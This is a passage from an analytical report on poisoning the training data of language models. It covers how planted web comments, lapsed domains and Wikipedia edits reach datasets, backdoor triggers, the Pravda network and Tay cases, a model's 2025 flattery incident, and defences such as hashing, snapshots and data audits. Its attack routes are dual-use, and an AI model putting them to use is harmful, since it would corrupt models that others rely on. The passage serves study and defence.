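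Neither weakness affects most of the text used to train language models. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a new owner cannot change a copy already in the archive. Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. Together with its sister project Wikibooks, it supplied 0.067 per cent of the documents (6.67 million of 9.97 billion) in the pool from which the *Olmo 3* developers drew their training data.

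### Text posted on other people's pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the source of the brand-preference experiment, also examined the rest of the web. Its researchers asked how often text that outsiders post on ordinary websites would reach a training set. They call their method HalfLife, and it multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes outside text}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

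Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with test text, without posting anything on a real site. Extraction software kept the test text in 71.9 per cent of cases.

For the last probability they used the filters from *Olmo 3*. The rule-based filters kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of what remained. Multiplied together, these give 5.5 per cent. The complete calculation is

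$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13 per cent. Out of a million crawled pages, 34,000 would have comments, and the extracted text of about 24,400 would include the planted comment. Some 7,000 of these would pass the rule-based filters, 2,800 the language filters and 1,300 the quality filter.

Most of the losses had little to do with the comment's content, because the filters assess a whole page at a time and usually keep or remove a comment along with the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, and the researchers did not consider the difference from 5.5 per cent significant. Removing duplicate documents had no effect in this test.

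The researchers point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 0.13 per cent is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of a pool that had already been through most of the filters. The rule-based and language filters in *Olmo 3* removed about 85 per cent of crawled documents. If deduplication affects all pages equally, the pages with planted comments would make up nearly 0.9 per cent of the remaining documents, which would widen the gap with Wikipedia.

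The gap almost closes when measured by the amount of text instead of the number of documents. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the average web document in the *Olmo 3* pool has about 840 tokens. With one such comment on each page, the planted text would make up about 0.05 per cent of the pool's tokens, compared with Wikipedia's 0.04 per cent. The paper's comparison with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor is also weaker, because those documents were more than 30 times as long as the comments.

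The 0.13 per cent estimate is also a ceiling, because it assumes that an attacker has posted on every page with comments, and some of those pages may not accept new comments from everyone. In a larger count by the same researchers, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, allowed posting without an account. If an attacker could post only on such pages, and they passed the later steps as often as the rest, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent. HalfLife also does not account for spam filters and moderators, which may remove a comment before a crawler arrives.

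### Why advertisements do not get through

HalfLife found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the same Common Crawl archive. Advertising might otherwise be an easier way to get poisoned text into the archive, because advertising networks place material on a huge number of sites and the sites' owners usually don't approve each item.

When a person opens a web page, the browser runs a program that auctions an empty advertising slot and fetches the winning advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs, so it stores only the empty slot. In the archive, 92.9 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders and 0.15 per cent were image banners. The researchers could not classify the other 6.9 per cent.

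Some crawlers do run the programs, as a browser would. When the researchers ran them on 10,000 of the pages, most slots filled. But 75.9 per cent of the advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose content browsers keep apart from the rest of the page for security. Another 5.6 per cent of the slots contained text within the page itself, but none of it came from an advertiser. It consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray program code.

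The second probability in the calculation is close to zero for advertisements, so the result is too, however many pages carry them. That probability is much higher for comments because most sites include them in the page's own text. The number of pages where an outsider can place something is therefore a poor guide to how much of it reaches a training set, and each channel needs its own estimate. The result for advertisements does not extend to sponsored articles or other material that a site's owner adds to the page directly, which the researchers did not study.

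### How far the estimates apply elsewhere

HalfLife simulates how web pages reach a training set, while *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed real pages. Some opponents of AI run websites that give crawlers machine-generated text, either to waste the crawlers' time or to spoil the training data. The researchers identified eight such sites from public posts and searched for them in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026.

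They found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites. The other five show how easily a page can drop out during crawling. One blocked AI crawlers, one produced its text only in a visitor's browser, one returned only messages refusing the request, one served ordinary blog posts, and one was not in the archive.

The researchers then checked FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl up to June 2025. Earlier crawls had saved 53 pages from one of the sites. The two crawls that the researchers searched contained 36 of these pages, one of which had reached FineWeb. When they ran the site's archived pages through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0 per cent passed, so about one of the 36 would be expected to get through. This match is some evidence that simulated filtering gives realistic results, though it rests on a single page. The site's owner also controlled the whole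 page, unlike someone who posts a comment.

In their other tests, the amount of text that got through depended heavily on the filters. They took text with deliberate errors from one of the services and ran it through reconstructions of three public pipelines. The pipeline for a dataset called C4 kept 50.8 per cent of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0 per cent and DCLM's kept 0.1 per cent. None of them removed the text because it was wrong. A single rule about the form of words caused most of the losses, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

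The results for computer code were similar. A public pipeline for code kept 93.6 per cent of the service's samples and 95.0 per cent of ordinary code, although two thirds of the samples that people checked had errors. The test assumed the code had already reached public repositories, where code datasets get their material.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) changed only the program that extracts text from web pages, and found that substantially different pages passed the same filters. HalfLife used one extractor and one set of filters, so its figure of 5.5 per cent could be far too high or too low for another developer.

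The practices of the largest laboratories are harder to assess. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) outlines Meta's process, which uses the company's own extraction software, rules against outliers and repetition, and a quality classifier trained on another model's judgements. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes blocking known malicious domains and using language models to score each document on several measures, including factual accuracy. Such scoring might catch false claims that the *Olmo 3* filters would let through, but it would be less likely to remove a one-sided comment with no factual errors. The HalfLife researchers acknowledge that major laboratories' crawlers may also differ from Common Crawl in which sites they visit or how often they visit them.

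## Has anyone poisoned a deployed model?

The experiments and estimates so far concern what an attacker could do. Showing that someone has poisoned a model in public use takes evidence of three things:

1. Someone placed or altered material in order to change what models learn.
2. The material entered the training data of a particular model.
3. The released model behaves differently because of it.

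A campaign can publish for years without getting past a developer's filters, and a page can enter a training set without noticeably affecting the model. An effect on the model's behaviour is usually the hardest to show, because it requires comparing the model with one that did not train on the material and ruling out live search as the source of the behaviour.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. It was soon posting racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The company blamed a "coordinated attack".

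Whether this was data poisoning depends on how Tay produced the messages. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from its conversations and learned to respond in new ways, which would make every user a supplier of training data. But users could also tell Tay to repeat a message word for word, and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. A chatbot can do both without learning anything. A Washington Post journalist also suspected that Microsoft's staff had started to edit Tay's replies, because several were almost identical.

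If Tay's attackers meant to teach it, Tay clearly meets the first test. It also meets the second in a general way, because users' messages fed into the system. Better evidence for the third test would be hateful replies to people who had not asked for them, with a record linking those replies to what Tay had learned from others. Without a count that separates learned messages from copied ones, Tay is only a partial example of poisoning.

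### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages. In November 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* reported that it had roughly 90 sites and more than 6 million articles. Researchers call the network's suspected aim "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with text so that language models will be trained on it or find it in searches.

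There is reasonable evidence that the network aims to shape the answers of language models. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab considers this almost certain. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He was speaking about Russian propaganda in general, so his remark is weaker evidence of this network's intent.

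It is disputed whether a Moscow-based news network has succeeded in poisoning chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 48.2 per cent of answers identified the claims as disinformation and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive. NewsGuard's summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which points to search at least as much as to training.

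Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. All 34 of those answers were to NewsGuard's questions or to questions the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. No answer to a question about a widely reported claim, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, cited a Pravda site.

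Their explanation is the "data void", a topic that reliable outlets hardly cover, so a search finds little except propaganda. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts the two separately. The Russia-focused publication Riddle argues that the two audits are compatible, since both found that propaganda is most effective on neglected subjects.

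Later audits used different questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested four chatbots in five languages for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation in July 2026. The Global Disinformation Index (2026), in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, chose topics with little mainstream coverage. The largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covered the 2026 Latvian election and included 18,263 answers.

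| Audit | Subject of the questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of well-known and obscure false claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine, in neutral and slanted wording | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
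| GDI | Contested claims on poorly covered topics | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced |

These figures measure different things. Citing a source is different from endorsing it, and questions about neglected topics will produce far more false answers than questions that resemble ordinary use. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reported from a larger, automated audit that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. The rate was lower still for general questions about Ukraine, and when chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

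Several findings point to live search. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, partly because citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the election. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the Pravda network. But citations show what a chatbot retrieved, so they can't show what it learned in training. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers without ever citing a Pravda site. It may have found those claims on other sites, learned them in training or made them up. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out that it made them up.

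Deliberate manipulation can also benefit from data voids. If reliable outlets ignore a subject, a campaign's pages may make up most of what search results and training sets contain about it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda sites target such gaps, because the sites mass-translate pro-Kremlin material on every subject, including those that Western media cover. That is a fair argument about the network's strategy, but publishing so many articles would still fill some gaps, even without targeting them.

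### What reached the training data

DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda articles by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Developers who use the archive could therefore have trained on any articles that passed their filters.

To see what a model had learned, the researchers used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which continues text instead of answering questions and has no live search. They gave it the first sentence of an article and checked whether it wrote the rest. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether models have absorbed them. The model did reproduce a January 2023 article almost word for word, including false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The article came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster,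 and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

This is strong evidence that the text was in the training data of a released model, which satisfies the second test. It doesn't satisfy the first, because RT publishes for human readers and the researchers offer no evidence that it wrote this article to influence a model. It doesn't satisfy the third either, because completing the article from its opening sentence doesn't show that training on it changed how the model answers questions about the laboratories.

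Common Crawl had archived almost 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian propaganda operation, but the model completed none of the articles that the researchers tried. Most pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread propaganda, load their text with a program that the crawler does not run, so the archived copies are empty. But some press releases on the same sites were in plain text, and the model reproduced one about a Chinese state documentary.

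DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The small amount of text is a reason for caution about that prediction. If each article had 500 tokens and every one passed the filters, the 40,000 articles would make up 0.00013 per cent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3. The lowest rate in the brand-preference experiment was higher, at 0.001 per cent, and most of its effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning. However, the articles could be a large share of the text on a subject that few others write about.

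Some developers already treat the network as a threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for 34 European languages, reports removing Pravda domains from the training data. It warns that some contamination probably remains and that the model may occasionally reflect Russian propaganda. The developers had not yet measured how often this happens.

### Campaigns that announce themselves

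With the Pravda network, researchers have to infer the aim. Several other campaigns state theirs openly.

The oldest of these is Nightshade, a program that lets artists subtly alter their pictures to damage image generators that train on them. GZERO Media's *Warning* describes it as a defence that copyright holders use to stop AI models from taking their work. Artists who use it this way intend to affect the models, which meets the first test. Meeting the other two would require evidence that a particular image generator trained on the altered pictures and became worse as a result.

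Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has the wider stated aim of damaging machine intelligence, which its website describes as a threat to the human species (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project asks website owners to serve AI crawlers computer code with hidden errors, and promises a practically endless supply. An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Landymore writes that it is not yet clear how many sites will take part or how easily developers can filter the code out.

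The third campaign is a Reddit community for people who want to poison AI systems, with 46,000 followers by August 2026. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), its members once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that President Trump had died of rabies. The summary appears to have since been corrected. Like the hot-dog hoax, this probably worked through live search rather than training. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the community because its posts are clearly satire.

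Robbie Ford, a Monash University researcher, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective" at influencing what an AI system presents as true. The DuckDuckGo case supports his claim for search, but not for training. The closest evidence about training is the single page from an anti-AI website that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in FineWeb. They did not show that the page changed a model.

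A campaign to make models worse in general is also harder to carry out than a simple backdoor attack with 250 documents, because general damage depends more on the poison's share of the data. Errors in code might do more harm in a narrow area of programming, where there is less correct code to outweigh them.

### Protest and harm to others

Three researchers at Monash University argue in *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (Stuff, 2026) that poisoning can be a kind of civil disobedience. They compare it with sabotage by workers in labour disputes, and suggest it may be justified if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They acknowledge it may be a crime under American or British computer-misuse law. Thomson, who studies visual communication, presents poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights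 of artists and users.

The Monash researchers also raise the main objection, which is that people trust AI systems too much and may suffer the consequences if poisoning makes answers less accurate. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warned of collateral damage. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can manipulate models in this way, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content.

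The objection is stronger for some kinds of poisoning than others. An artist who alters her own pictures affects only models that train on them, and the likely result is a worse image. Faulty code could end up in software used by people who have never heard of the dispute. A campaign that changes no model harms none of these people, but it also puts little pressure on AI companies beyond the cost of filtering. The comparison with civil disobedience has another weakness. The philosopher John Rawls, whom the Monash researchers quote in support, considered civil disobedience a public act, but a poisoned example works only if the developer doesn't notice it.

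### Why a lack of confirmed cases would prove little

None of these cases meets all three tests. Nor does OpenAI's sycophancy incident of 2025, in which users' feedback helped to make a released model too flattering, because nobody had planned it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would be to discover a real case. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has poisoned a particular model, and let $d$ be the probability that a successful attack would have become public by now. If nobody has reported one, and false reports do not occur, the probability becomes

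$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20 per cent. The absence of a report lowers the probability to 2.4 per cent if nine in ten attacks would become public, but only to 18.4 per cent if one in ten would.

For backdoors, $d$ is probably low, because ordinary use and standard tests seldom include the trigger. Outsiders can seldom check the training data of commercial models, and Maristany de las Casas concludes that this limited access makes it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale. Outsiders often cannot examine the base models either. DFRLab used a model about two generations old because large base models are rarely released. A developer that found a backdoor in its own product might also prefer to fix it quietly.

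A slight political or commercial slant would also be hard to trace because models pick up slants from ordinary text. An investigator who found one would still have to show that planted text had caused it. But if crude sabotage had made a popular chatbot noticeably worse at programming, many users would have run into the errors, and the saboteurs would have had good reason to claim credit.

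## What do restrictions on sources prevent?

A developer can restrict who writes to its training data without knowing whether anyone has ever tried to poison it. Most controls address one weakness, such as web addresses that change hands or articles that anyone can edit, and all of them require the developer to give up some data, time or money.

### Hashes for listed files

A dataset that is a list of web addresses is vulnerable because the image at an address can change after someone has checked it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues recommend, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the list includes the fingerprint $h$ of each original image, anyone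 who downloads an image $x'$ keeps it only if

$$H(x') = h$$

Checking images against a list of fingerprints stops the attack through lapsed domains, provided that the fingerprints come from the original images and nobody has tampered with the list. The check shows only that an image hasn't changed since the list was made, so an image poisoned before then still passes.

The check also rejects images with harmless changes, because a website that resizes or recompresses a picture gives it a new fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. Strict checking would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of those still online. That is about 50 times the number of CC-3M images on lapsed domains.

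A perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking images similar fingerprints, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, and the poisoned images in clean-label attacks already look normal.

A narrower test would reject only domains that have changed hands and now serve different images. Carlini and colleagues looked for such domains when they searched CC-3M for past attacks. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. This test would lose very little data, but it would miss an attacker who had broken into a site instead of buying it.

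### Snapshots that give moderators time

Hashes don't help with a source that is supposed to change, such as Wikipedia. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences against this.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to reverse vandalism. If an article's turn could come at any moment in 24 hours, the chance of copying it while a 2.5-hour edit was online would be

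$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.10$$

so about 90 per cent of such edits would miss the snapshot. The protection would be weaker if an attacker kept restoring the edit from new accounts.

The other proposal is to copy the articles, wait, and apply trusted moderators' corrections before publishing the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent, so a fifth as much would remain in the snapshot. A day's delay matters little for pretraining data, which is usually months old by the time a model comes out. The moderators must be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete legitimate text.

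Both methods depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they protect less-read articles and smaller language editions less well. They also do not stop a subtle change that moderators would accept.

### Trusting some web pages less

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, which have no official version to check against and often have no moderators. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests three controls on visitors' comments but does not test them.

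The most direct remedy is for extraction software to recognise comments and either delete them or filter them separately from the article. Existing filters usually keep or reject the whole page. The drawback is the loss of conversational text, which *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes as useful for teaching models to answer questions and hold a dialogue.

A developer could also include pages where anyone can comment without an account less often in the training data. Such pages are only about 0.8 per cent of crawled pages. If the developer included them a tenth as often, an attacker would need to post on ten times as many to get the same number of poisoned documents into the data. Pages that require an account to comment would be included as often as before, although on many sites anyone can create one.

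The third suggestion is to compare successive crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. Most new comments are harmless, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely. This method does not work for pages the crawler has not visited before, because there is no earlier version to compare.

Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people post, or moderating comments. The publishing software WordPress runs about 79 per cent of the pages that the researchers found open to anonymous posting, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments in their test. Changing those defaults could protect every developer at once, although existing sites might keep their old settings.

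Another approach is to trust information only if it appears in many places. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, recommends this for crawled data, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This would make it harder to poison a dataset through a few pages, but a large group of sites with the same material, such as the Pravda network, could pass the test. The rule would also discard accurate information that only one site has published.

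### Rewriting text before training

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. The comment study tested whether this removes poison. It added four kinds of planted text to documents that had passed its filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents | What the researchers looked for | Share that kept it |
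|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A repeated prompt after a trigger | 310 | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| An answer to a harmful request, with a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

This pattern arises because a good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning but drops odd wording. In the third row, the harmful answer remained in 70 per cent of documents, even though the trigger was usually gone. Rewriting is therefore a promising control for backdoors with artificial triggers, but a poor one for propaganda written in fluent prose. A trigger that is an ordinary topic or name might also survive more often, since it is part of the meaning, but the researchers did not report a separate test of that.

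They measured what was left in the text but did not train a model on it. A claim that survives rewriting may still have little effect on a model, because its influence can fade during fine-tuning, as the brand preferences did.

Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. The web documents left after the *Olmo 3* developers removed duplicates would require at least 27 billion paraphrases if they were split into paragraphs of at most 300 tokens, as in this test. The developer would also have to trust the model that wrote the paraphrases, since they would become the training data.

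### Training only on chosen sources

A developer can use an allow-list, which admits text only from approved sources, instead of trying to clean up text from across the web. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from projects that were trying to avoid copyright problems rather than poisoning.

The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It draws on 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and computer code. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. On more than half of the tests, the first model beat models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text. It was especially good at programming and academic knowledge, but did worse on two tests of everyday common sense.

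Those rival models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. An allow-list may not provide that much text. Even for the 1-trillion-token model, Kandpal and colleagues planned to repeat some sources up to six times, and some appeared up to 16 times in training the 2-trillion-token model.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared datasets by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. FineWeb, which comes from the open web, gave the best results on most tests, while the Common Pile gave the best results on two tests of academic knowledge. They suggest that the Common Pile lacks material relevant to common-sense questions, and note that it has little from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport.

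Restrictions on sources also reduce language coverage. The Common Pile is mainly English, and its developers filtered out other languages before training. Common Corpus, a collection of similar size, covers more languages but has much less English. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection that prioritises Dutch and includes computer code only if it has one of the four most common open-source licences.

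An allow-list keeps out unknown websites, but an approved source may accept text from strangers. The Common Pile includes wikis, StackExchange questions and answers, GitHub comments and public chat logs. An open licence permits people to reuse a text but doesn't establish who could have changed it. Books published before 1929 and old court decisions are much harder for an outsider to alter, if the digital copies are secure. To protect against poisoning, it would make more sense to rank sources by who can edit them than by their licences.

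The project's licence checks established some provenance. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several collections because they could not be confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They also checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels individually. But approving a website does not verify each page on it, and the approval can go out of date if the site changes hands.

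Repeating sources creates a further risk. If a developer repeats a source 16 times in the training data, any poisoned document in it also appears 16 times. Repetition can therefore make a small, trusted source a more valuable target than its size alone would make it.

Newer open models still train on web data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model that drew only 1.3 per cent of the tokens in its first training phase from a commercially licensed collection. Most of the rest came from public datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that outsiders can fully audit, but roughly 80 per cent of its 450 billion tokens come from the web. Its developers relied on filters that the datasets' publishers had applied, so any poison those filters missed could reach the model.

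### Which rules are binding?

The NSA guidance, published in May 2025, is advice, mainly for organisations that use AI, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says these organisations are "encouraged" to review it.

It recommends the hashes and snapshot controls that Carlini and colleagues proposed, along with measures to protect data once an organisation has it. It also recommends that anyone who revises a dataset sign the change digitally, and that a permanent log record where the data came from and what happened to it. These measures would help to expose a dishonest employee or an intruder, but a signature can't show that the original text wasn't already poisoned.

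The guidance also suggests that buyers consider asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate cannot cover poison that nobody has found. The guidance recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data properly avoid using it until there are better ways of establishing trust. It calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor", and says that prescribing exact methods is not yet practical.

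The agencies recommend adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This advice looks weaker now than when they gave it, because experiments by Souly and colleagues later in 2025 suggest that adding clean data does little against a simple backdoor. It still makes sense for poisoning meant to make a model worse in general.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and mitigations is a voluntary reference work and does not impose legal duties either.

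The baseline standard from ETSI (2025), a European standards organisation, uses firmer language. Developers "shall" keep an audit trail that covers their datasets, and "shall" check and clean their data, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. They "should" consider data poisoning when they analyse threats, and "should" document the sources of their training data. These are conditions for complying with the standard, and do not by themselves oblige anyone to adopt it. The standard's Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

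Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to include measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The measures must aim to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, but the article does not specify any particular control, such as hashes or allow-lists.

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The leasing-industry association Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. More detailed standards may follow. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* outlines a June 2025 draft of a European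 data standard with a section on poisoned data.

The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the information they must give depends on the kind of source, including public datasets, crawled pages, user interactions and synthetic data. The European Commission's explanatory notice says the summary will help people enforce their copyright and data-protection rights. A summary could also help researchers identify models that might have trained on a compromised source, but it would not show which individual pages got through the filters.

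### What developers disclose

Some developers, including those of JoyAI and TildeOpen, report excluding particular domains. The Soofi S developers list every source, how many tokens it supplied and how often they repeated it, but they do not publish the text of the commercially licensed collection.

This much detail is unusual among models with downloadable weights. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation for 41 releases against 24 points about pretraining. The 14 releases that also included substantial training code and data resources met an average of 16.1 points, partly because including these resources counted towards the score. The other 27, which included little beyond the weights, averaged 5.2. Of these, 23 gave the size of their training data, but only five adequately explained how the data was acquired, and none disclosed enough for outsiders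 to reconstruct it.

Newer releases were not consistently more open. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta named the sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion from each, but the report on Llama 3.1 gives only broad categories. Islam and Zaman did not examine closed models, and their scoring does not cover defences against poisoning. A low score therefore means that outsiders cannot check a developer's sources, though the developer may still protect them.

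Secrecy might have some security value, since attackers can learn from published sources and filters what they need to get past. The comment study raises this concern about open datasets and tests part of it. A language model repeatedly revised planted comments, using feedback on which earlier versions had passed the public filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. Those filters mostly evaluate the whole page, so knowing how they work gave little advantage to an attacker who controlled only a comment. The result might be different for one who controlled the whole page.

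## Can an audit of the data find poisoned examples?

Restricting sources does not help when the poison comes from an approved source. The developer can then try a data audit, in which people or software search the training data for items that should not be there. The simplest kind checks for wrong labels and would have exposed the older image backdoors. It does not detect clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct.

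Much of the text used to train chatbots has no labels. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that one published filter, which removes words that occur unusually often with a particular label, works only for text classification. An auditor can instead look for examples with high perplexity, meaning those that a language model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data, letting each filter flag at most 5 per cent of the clean examples. The perplexity filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples in one set of multiple-choice questions, and none of those whose trigger lay in the meaning of the text.

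The same study tested the filter that Wan and colleagues used, which removes the examples with the highest loss. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 0.5 if loss did not help to tell them apart. In three datasets it was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so the poisoned examples almost always had a lower loss. Removing the examples with the lowest loss would have worked here, but in the experiments by Wan and colleagues the poisoned examples tended to have a high loss, so a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell which end of the ranking to remove.

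### Looking for items that stand apart

A poisoned image may look normal to a person and still stand out in the features that a network computes from it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a method with five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the features of every image and subtract the class average.
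3. Find the direction in which these centred features vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction, squared.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

If $R(x_i)$ is the list of features for image $x_i$, $\bar{R}$ is the class average and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

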